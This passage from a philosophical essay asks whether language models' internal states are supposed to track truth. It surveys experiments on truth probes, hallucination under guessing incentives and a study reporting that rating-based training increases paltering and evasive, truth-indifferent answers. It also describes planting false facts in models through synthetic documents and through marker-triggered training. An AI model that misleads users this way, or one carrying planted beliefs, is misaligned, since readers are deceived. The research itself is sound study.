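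Millikan and the philosopher Jerry Fodor offer another account, in which people keep track of things in the world through what others say. A walker who can't recognise a curlew's call may rely on a friend to identify it, and the walker's concept is then about curlews because the friend's reports are. Butlin argues that a chatbot could likewise keep track of its users' headaches through what they write. The users' reports would sometimes be wrong, just as the friend may sometimes misidentify a bird.

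To the objection that a chatbot has never had a headache, Butlin replies that people can understand words for things they have never experienced, and mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and became a successful author. Her life shows how much a person can learn without sight or hearing, but it gives weaker support to the claim about chatbots, because she could still touch, taste, smell and feel pain.

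Even if this reply succeeds, Butlin's argument doesn't show that a word's function passes to states inside the model. He argues that if chatbots have concepts, word meanings can help determine what those concepts are about. To have concepts, a chatbot needs internal states whose functions concern things outside language. It must also be able to recombine what it represents. For example, if it can represent that skin is red and a plant is green, it must be able to represent that skin is green and a plant is red. Butlin thinks a medical chatbot could meet the first condition because of its job, not because of the words it uses. In 2021 he denied that GPT-3 met this condition, although Grindrod notes that he has since modified his position.

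Social externalism might therefore explain why a chatbot's state is about arthritis and not joint pain in general, but not why the state is supposed to be accurate. Having a concept also isn't enough for having a belief, since a pupil can have a concept of Canberra and only wonder whether it is on the coast.

Millikan's account of the indicative suggests a more direct route. If a sentence is supposed to produce a true belief in its hearer, the belief might get a derived function from the sentence. Before we could say that sentences in a model's training text give its states a truth-directed function in this way, we would have to know that those states were beliefs, or something very like them. Indicatives are supposed to produce beliefs, and people kept using them because of what they did for human hearers. They can have other effects that are not part of this function. A sentence produces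 a pattern of charge in a photocopier, for example, but nobody thinks the pattern is supposed to be a true belief.

### What a human learner brings

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a learner with no language has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up characters leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. A pupil who hears about Canberra for the first time is in a much better position because she has lived in a town, wanted to get to places, and learned that people can be wrong about how to reach them.

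A person's needs help explain why her beliefs should be true. If she wants to visit Australia's parliament, a false belief about the capital will send her to the wrong city. A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrates the difference such needs make. An octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages without ever seeing the islands. Then an islander builds a catapult and describes it. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the octopus could represent the catapult, partly because it is unclear whether any process of selection led the octopus to keep track of the catapult.

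Suppose the islanders start catapulting rocks into the octopus's part of the sea, and their messages are its only warning of where the rocks will land. The octopus would still learn about the catapult only through words, but a mistake could now kill it. This suggests that learning from words alone need not prevent a state from acquiring a truth-directed function, as long as something important to the learner depends on whether the state is accurate. In pre-training, nothing important to the model depends on this. Rewards for true answers can make accuracy matter in a similar way in post-training, though they usually cover a narrower range of situations than a person's needs do.

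Human learners also depend on other people to correct them. Reynolds separates the effects of past correction from the ability to correct new mistakes. An atlas is accurate partly because people found errors in earlier atlases, and a model that learns from it benefits from those corrections. But people also revise texts for reasons unrelated to truth. A model that learns from propaganda may inherit the effects of revisions made to fit a party's views.

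After training, a model can get new facts only from what it receives, such as a search result or a user's message. If Australia moved its capital next year, a model relying only on its training would still name Canberra. A user could correct it, but the correction would normally last only for that conversation, because it wouldn't change the numbers set by training. Some systems make corrections last longer by storing information and loading it into later conversations. Without such storage, the chatbot in Butlin's tattoo example might make the same mistake with the next patient.

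Reynolds presents this as an account of what makes systems accurate, not as a theory of meaning. When we combine it with a historical theory of functions, past corrections can help give a state its function if they help explain why training kept that state, while present corrections help the state perform that function. A state could therefore still have the function of matching the facts in a model that nobody can correct any more, although it would match them less well as the facts changed.

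People may also have an evolved capacity for learning from testimony. Graham holds that understanding and filtering what others say have the function of producing true beliefs. If Graham is right, the pupil's new belief about Canberra has a truth-directed function as soon as she forms it. The teacher's sentence may determine what she believes, but the belief would get its truth-directed function from the general capacity that produced it. So even in people, a belief learned from a sentence may not inherit its truth-directed function from that sentence.

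Pre-training gives a language model part of the capacity to filter out unreliable claims, because the model learns to tell careless writers from well-informed ones. But recognising that an essay is careless makes a pupil less likely to believe its claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, whereas it makes the model more likely to write "Sydney", because the model is predicting what a careless writer would say. Post-training might turn this sensitivity into something more like a filter by rewarding the model for true answers regardless of what careless writers would say.

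### Readers, layers and written reasoning

On Millikan's theory, what a representation is supposed to match depends largely on its consumer, the system that responds to it. The main consumers of a chatbot's sentences are human readers. A pupil who uses the sentence about Canberra to label a map succeeds only if Canberra is the capital, regardless of how the model works.

The consumers of a model's inner states are other parts of the model. Each layer of the network receives lists of numbers from the layer before and passes new lists to the next. In pre-training, the later layers perform their function if the final probabilities fit what people write. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to one method of producing embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and concludes that these embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear.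 In many models, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a list close to the embedding of "queen". If Mallory's account applies to these embeddings, the calculation would presumably be about where the four words occur, not about kings and queens.

This conclusion about embeddings needn't apply to every state in a post-trained chatbot. If training rewards correct answers, the later layers succeed only when they help produce correct answers, and whether they do can depend on facts such as which city is the capital.

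Human readers might also affect what a chatbot's inner states are for, even though they never respond to those states directly. In Millikan's honey bee example, a state in the bee's brain guides its dance, and the immediate consumer of that state is the mechanism that produces the dance. Yet the state is supposed to match the location of the nectar, because hives did better when other bees followed the dance and found food. Similarly, readers' successes could help give a chatbot's inner states a truth-directed function if they influenced which networks a company kept. This is an inference from Millikan's example, and it depends on how strong the feedback is. People do complain to AI companies about false answers, but those complaints can give the states a function only if they affect training or the choice of a network.

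A chatbot also responds to its own sentences. It generates text by repeatedly taking in what it has written so far, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Millière and Buckner, this lets them solve multi-step problems that they couldn't solve in one pass through the network. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then add the results and answer 391. If it had written 41 instead of 51, it would have answered 381, and an automatic check would have rejected it.

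If training keeps the practice of writing such steps because true ones lead to correct answers, the steps acquire a truth-directed function from the model's use of them. They would have this function even if no person read them, and whether or not their words had inherited one from English. The same network would be both producer and consumer of the steps.

However, models don't always use their written reasoning in this way. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Writing such steps may help for some other reason, perhaps because it gives the network more opportunity to compute. In that case, their function would not depend on truth. In the multiplication example, a researcher could change 51 to 41 and see whether the answer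 became 381. That would show whether the model relied on the written step, but not why training had kept the practice of writing it.

Rereading its own work also gives a model only a limited check on its mistakes. Reynolds stresses that a check is useful to the extent that it doesn't repeat the error it is meant to catch. A model that wrote 41 by mistake may miss the error when it rereads the line. If it runs a program it wrote, any error message depends on whether the program worked and not just on what the model predicted.

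### From answering a question to believing the answer

Even an inner state with a truth-directed function might not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive, and ask whether what models write is stable enough to explain by their goals. Millière and Buckner think many systems that combine a model with memory and other tools arguably meet a standard of agency that Butlin proposed in 2025, because these systems adjust their behaviour to achieve goals over several steps. They add that developers still specify most of those goals.

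The pupil's belief that Canberra is the capital can affect how she labels a map, where she sends a letter to the government and where she goes to see parliament. A state in a model would be a better candidate for a belief if it guided answers about embassies, flights and elections as well as helping complete the phrase "the capital of Australia is". If it only helped complete the phrase, it would be more like a memorised line, even if training had kept it because the line was true.

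Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs, without relying on functions. Millière and Buckner explain that the argument starts from the fact that people reliably and literally describe chatbots as answering questions. Cappelen and Dever hold that answering a question presupposes a network of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answers questions also justifies us in saying that it has those beliefs and intentions.

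But people also say that an atlas answered their question, and they don't conclude that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that an atlas can't handle a follow-up question or explain what it meant. That is a real difference, but the argument then depends on what a chatbot can do, not on the word "answer", and a teleosemanticist will still want to know whether the states behind those abilities are supposed to be true.

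## What experiments show about truth in models trained on human text

Experiments that record or alter a language model's internal activity can show whether training on human text gives the model states that track truth, meaning states that differ depending on whether a statement is true. If researchers also know how developers trained the model, they can gather evidence about whether training kept those states because they tracked truth.

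These experiments cannot show that a model's words inherited a function from human language, because that depends on whether the words descend from earlier words by copying and on why people kept using the earlier ones. The experiments mostly provide evidence about the functions that training gives a model's inner states, and only indirect evidence about its sentences.

### When a resemblance counts

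Researchers have found many resemblances between a model's internal states and the world, such as the rough map of places inside Llama-2, but a resemblance alone proves little. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a state represents something by resembling it only if the model uses the resemblance and the resemblance helps explain the model's success at its task.

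This condition has two parts. First, later steps in the model's processing must respond to the structure in question. The pattern of colours among a person's neurons might happen to match something in their surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the model must succeed because the match is close. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help the frog catch flies. A rat's brain probably meets both parts. It has cells that are active in particular places, with strong links between the cells for neighbouring places, and several theories hold that rats use these links to plan routes.

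An experiment on capital cities supports the first part. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models name a country's capital partly by adding a particular list of numbers to an internal state. When the researchers took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while a model was processing "China", the model produced "Beijing". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of how the models do it.

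The second part is harder to test because it depends on what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Chen and colleagues altered the internal states of two models so that those states matched the real locations of cities less well, and the models became worse at naming the country each city is in. But the models had only been pre-trained, and pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. The researchers also didn't compare this change with one that made the states match patterns of words less well. Their result shows that the models use these states, but not whether the states help because they match the cities' real locations or because they match what people write about the cities.

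### Truth, common belief and likely wording

A model's internal state that responds differently to two sentences might be tracking whether they are true, whether people believe them, or whether their wording is likely. The table shows how a sentence can have some of these properties without the others, assuming that most people wrongly think Sydney is Australia's capital.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do most people believe it? | Is the last word a likely one? |
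|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | No | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | Yes | No | Less likely than "Sydney" |

Sentences containing "not" help distinguish whether a statement is true from how likely its wording is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, along with their negations. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probability that the largest model assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false.

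They then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger models. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely wording did worse than chance on sets of statements where the likely wording was usually false. So the models had information about truth beyond how likely the words were.

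To test whether the models used this information, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones, then added the difference to a model's activity while it read a false statement. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With a difference taken from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. A difference taken from likely and unlikely wording scored a surprisingly high 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because nearly all the true statements in that test also had likely wording.

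These results count against the idea that a model's states track only which word is likely to come next. They are still compatible with the view that pre-training gives states functions that concern only text, because the states may track what people assert. People seldom assert that Paris is not in France, even if "France" is a likely next word after "Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed".

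### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the state usually marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence:** the state treats sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
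- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent too, since those beliefs are roughly consistent.

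Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. Results were strong for accuracy, since large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and for use, since changing the relevant states reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found a signal that was consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, including a minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief because of the role it plays in the system.

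This is stronger evidence than a single accurate probe. It supports the view that models represent the world, because it would be odd for one signal to be accurate about many subjects and guide a model's answers if the model did not use the distinction between true and false. But a signal that tracked common belief could meet all four requirements on uncontroversial statements. The requirements also concern what a state does now, whereas a teleosemanticist needs to know why the state is there.

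### Copied falsehoods and truthful writers

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, uses questions that many people answer falsely, so it separates truth from popular belief. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the early results, models copied human falsehoods and larger models were generally less truthful. A follow-up in 2022 found that truthfulness rose again above a certain size. The models of that time were far weaker than today's, so their scores don't show how often a current chatbot repeats popular errors. The scores did fit Butlin's expectation that a model trained to continue text would repeat common misconceptions.

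Joshi and colleagues asked how a model could tell truth from falsehood when nobody labels its training text. They suggest that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts, and that a model learns to recognise this type of writer, which they call a persona. If so, a model might pick up a persona from the question alone. Using probes, they could predict from a model's activity, before it had written anything, whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions were better than chance but far from perfect, scoring about 65% on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

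They also trained a model called Alpaca further on different sets of answers and judged its replies to new questions. The table gives the percentage of replies they judged truthful on TruthfulQA and on a separate set of misconceptions.

| Further training | TruthfulQA | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA questions | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA questions | 6.7% | 30.7% |
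| Ordinary quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training questions were unrelated to the test questions. For example, the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't imply that a single day's weather doesn't reflect the climate. Yet training on true answers made other answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, while training on quiz questions did not. The improvement on the separate set of misconceptions was well within the margin of error, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, which a model could learn as a shortcut. But truthfulness fell sharply on both sets after training on false answers, which suggests that something general had changed.

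This supports the suggestion that post-training can select a general mechanism for answering truthfully and not just many separate habits. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, which suggests that most of what the mechanism needs is already there after pre-training. On a historical theory of functions, post-training could have given this existing structure a new function, as natural selection did with the penguin's flipper.

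A second experiment, with invented arithmetic, shows how such a structure might arise. Joshi and colleagues simulated several writers of equations and gave each operation a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Some writers nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones. A small model trained on these equations learned to predict how a truthful writer would use an operation, even if it had never seen that writer use it. It did so only when truthful writers formed a group, not when each writer was right about different operations. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activity, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. For the most untruthful writer, a probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time.

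So a model that continues a careless essay with "Sydney" might still contain information about Canberra. This result fits well with Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that models represent the facts as a means of predicting text. But the experimenters chose at random which meaning of each operation to call true, and nothing outside the text made that meaning correct. If they had swapped all the labels, the equations would have shown the same kind of pattern, with two groups of writers following two sets of rules. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which writers agree with each other, without necessarily representing what is true.

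### Why a signal for truth might help prediction

Even if a model has a signal for truth, the signal may be a by-product with no function. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that pre-training would favour such a signal because false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to write next that the earth is flat, so detecting the first falsehood helps a model predict the second.

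They worked this out for an artificial text in which every example contains two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Churchill was British". With probability ρ both statements are true. Otherwise, the last word of each is replaced by a random one. If there are very many words to choose from, a model that can tell whether the first statement is true reduces its average error on the second by:

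H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The benefit, in the units used earlier for pre-training, is 0.69 if half the examples are true, 0.50 if 80% are, and 0.06 if 99% are. It is greatest when true and false examples are equally common and disappears when every example is true.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on text that was 99% true, the models memorised the facts within about 1,000 steps. A signal that separated true from false statements appeared only after about 7,500 steps. Around then, the models also became less confident in the usual answer after a false statement. The models appear to compare the word they have memorised for a subject with the word in the text, and to predict from a mismatch that the next statement will be unreliable too.

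Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. The correct ending of a sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards the average for true statements, the correct ending usually became more likely again, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and found that two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An article that truthfully reports that a strike and a march did not happen would count as containing two falsehoods.

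Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that pre-training can favour a state for tracking truth. The signal lowers the model's error by separating true statements from false ones, so it would satisfy a teleosemanticist who allows that a means of predicting text can have a function of its own. However, Ravfogel and colleagues identify truth with whatever answer is most frequent in the training text, and their false answers are random, so no false answer is common. If 70% of passages named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would presumably treat "Canberra" as the mismatch. The signal's function would then be to mark agreement with most of the text, which is often a good guide to truth but is not the same thing.

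### Learning which sources to trust

People learn from testimony partly by noticing who has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn to do something similar. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about the people. For example, a definition might be "xyz stands for Cleopatra," and an answer might be "xyz was a queen." Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as its source. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the other never did.

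In a second stage, the model received new definitions from both sources, without any questions that could show which were right. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. In another version, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable source was wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on the reliable source's few wrong definitions than on the unreliable source's few right ones.

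This goes beyond recognising that an essay is careless and predicting more careless statements. The model absorbed less from a source that had been wrong, much as a pupil would. This gives some support to the idea that a model can learn, from text alone, part of the filter that Graham thinks makes testimony reliable. But one result is hard to explain this way. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions from a new source than with those from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why.

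In this experiment, a source counted as reliable because its definitions helped the model predict other text. If a thousand websites repeated a mistake, a source that shared it would help in the same way. The result is therefore consistent with the view that models track only what people write, because the model may have learned which texts agree with the rest.

### Rewards for guessing and for pleasing

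Post-training can reward a model for being right, but the effect depends on how answers are scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently for two reasons. First, when nothing in the pre-training text allows a model to distinguish a fact from a plausible falsehood, some errors follow from the statistics alone. Second, most tests of models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

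Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was greater than c/(1 + c), or 75% if c is 3. A hearer deciding whether to rely on a report can use the same kind of threshold. The usual test sets the threshold at zero, even though a person who acts on a wrong answer may lose a lot.

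A model trained to guess can still have a truth-directed function. A guess earns a point only when it is true, so truth explains why training kept the habit of guessing. The behavior Kalai and colleagues describe is better understood as a truth-directed function that the model performs unreliably, because its rewards don't account for the harm that errors do to readers. To fix this, they propose changing how existing tests score uncertain answers.

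Training on human ratings raises a more serious doubt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training significantly increased bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The paper introduces an index of a model's indifference to truth and a test with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Asking models to reason in writing before answering increased some forms of bullshit, especially empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In political contexts, the most common form was vague wording that avoids a definite claim.

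These findings favour the view that ratings can give a model the function of pleasing people. Someone who thinks sentences inherit their function from English can instead say that a chatbot's empty or misleading sentences are still supposed to inform readers but fail to, which would explain why readers have reason to complain about them. Paltering is an awkward case for this interpretation, because each sentence may give the reader a true belief while the answer as a whole misleads. As with the person who has eaten only a peanut, the problem involves what the reader takes the speaker to mean as well as the words themselves.

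### Planted falsehoods

If a model learns from testimony, false testimony should mislead it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply training can implant a false claim in a model. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, some plausible and some absurd.

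The trained models applied the planted claims to related tasks as well as repeating them. When asked for code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, they took the higher temperature into account. They also kept affirming most of the claims when challenged directly. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Telling a model without this training that the claim was true also affected its answers, but it often stopped affirming the claim when challenged.

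Training models to accept absurd claims worked less well. A model trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

Training on false documents kept states that fitted those documents because they reduced the model's error, so truth cannot explain why they were kept. This is weak evidence that models' states simply follow the text, whether it is true or not. A person who read thousands of forged documents would probably be taken in too, and we would not infer that human beliefs are not supposed to be true. Models' resistance to absurd claims is more informative. It suggests that a new claim has to fit with what the model has already learned, which is one way people protect themselves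 from false testimony. But the resistance could also just reflect how much text contradicting the claim the model had already seen. Slocum and colleagues chose their categories by how strongly a claim conflicts with existing knowledge, so the two explanations predict much the same results.

More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat almost any claim as true if it appears between special markers. The training documents covered thousands of claims, most of them false, and each document came after its claim, which was placed between the markers. They then put a false claim that the model had never seen between the markers and asked questions about it. They counted an answer only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. The share of such answers rose from 9% for the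 original model to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000.

They also tested whether the model internally represented the fact as false. They translated activity in the middle of the network into words and measured how strongly words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false statement between the markers. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than when it recalled something true. The trained model could still distinguish real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, so it had not lost that general ability. However, its new commitments were weaker than those of models trained on a single falsehood, and it abandoned them more easily when a user disagreed.

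Sutradhar and Roger selected these states for agreeing with whatever was between the markers. On a historical theory, this agreement is the obvious candidate for their function, yet by several measures the states looked like ordinary knowledge. This shows in practice why testing a finished model can't settle what its states are supposed to do. It also means that a signal that usually accompanies true statements might have the function of marking what the model should take for granted in its current context.

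### Separating truth from what people believe

A model can keep a belief apart from a fact when a prompt describes both. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The two colours seem to occupy the same kind of slot inside the model, and a separate mechanism selects which one a question is about. When the researchers moved the contents of the slot from one case to the other, the answer shifted 87% to 95% of the way, depending on the model.

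This shows that models can distinguish what is true from what is believed. But the prompt gives the real colour, so the model only needs to keep track of two statements. During training, by contrast, nobody tells the model which passages about Australia are mistaken.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes a test of whether a model uses a match between its states and the world or a match between its states and patterns of words. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with the capital, "Abuja". Researchers could alter a model's states to match the real list of capitals more closely, and separately alter them to match these word patterns more closely. The change that improved the model's performance more would show which match the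 model was using. Performance would mean predicting text for a model with only pre-training, and giving true answers for one that developers had rewarded for them.

The two lists differ partly because people write about Sydney for many reasons, and many of them know that it isn't the capital. So the test would separate truth from word patterns better than it would separate truth from belief. To separate truth from belief, researchers need subjects on which most people are wrong, as in TruthfulQA. Even there, Joshi and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept. Experts' corrections are in the training text too, so a model that does well might be tracking expert opinion.

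Testing a model on questions that nobody could answer when it was trained would rule out this possibility. If a model correctly multiplies two long numbers that no one has multiplied before, it can't be repeating anyone's belief about the result. But we couldn't learn much about the Canberra case from success at multiplication, because a country's capital can't be calculated. A model that learns only from text has to rely on what people say about it, as does a pupil who has never been to Australia. For both, following well-informed people is a way of following the truth, except when those people are wrong.

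To find out whether a model's states have the function of tracking what is true or what people believe, researchers would have to vary the training as well as test the result. They could take two copies of the same model and a set of questions on which raters share false beliefs, then reward one copy for answers the raters accept and the other for answers that an independent check shows to be true. If the same internal signal came to track the raters' beliefs in the first copy and the facts in the second, the difference in rewards would explain why. That would be direct evidence that training can favour a state for being true and not merely for being believed.
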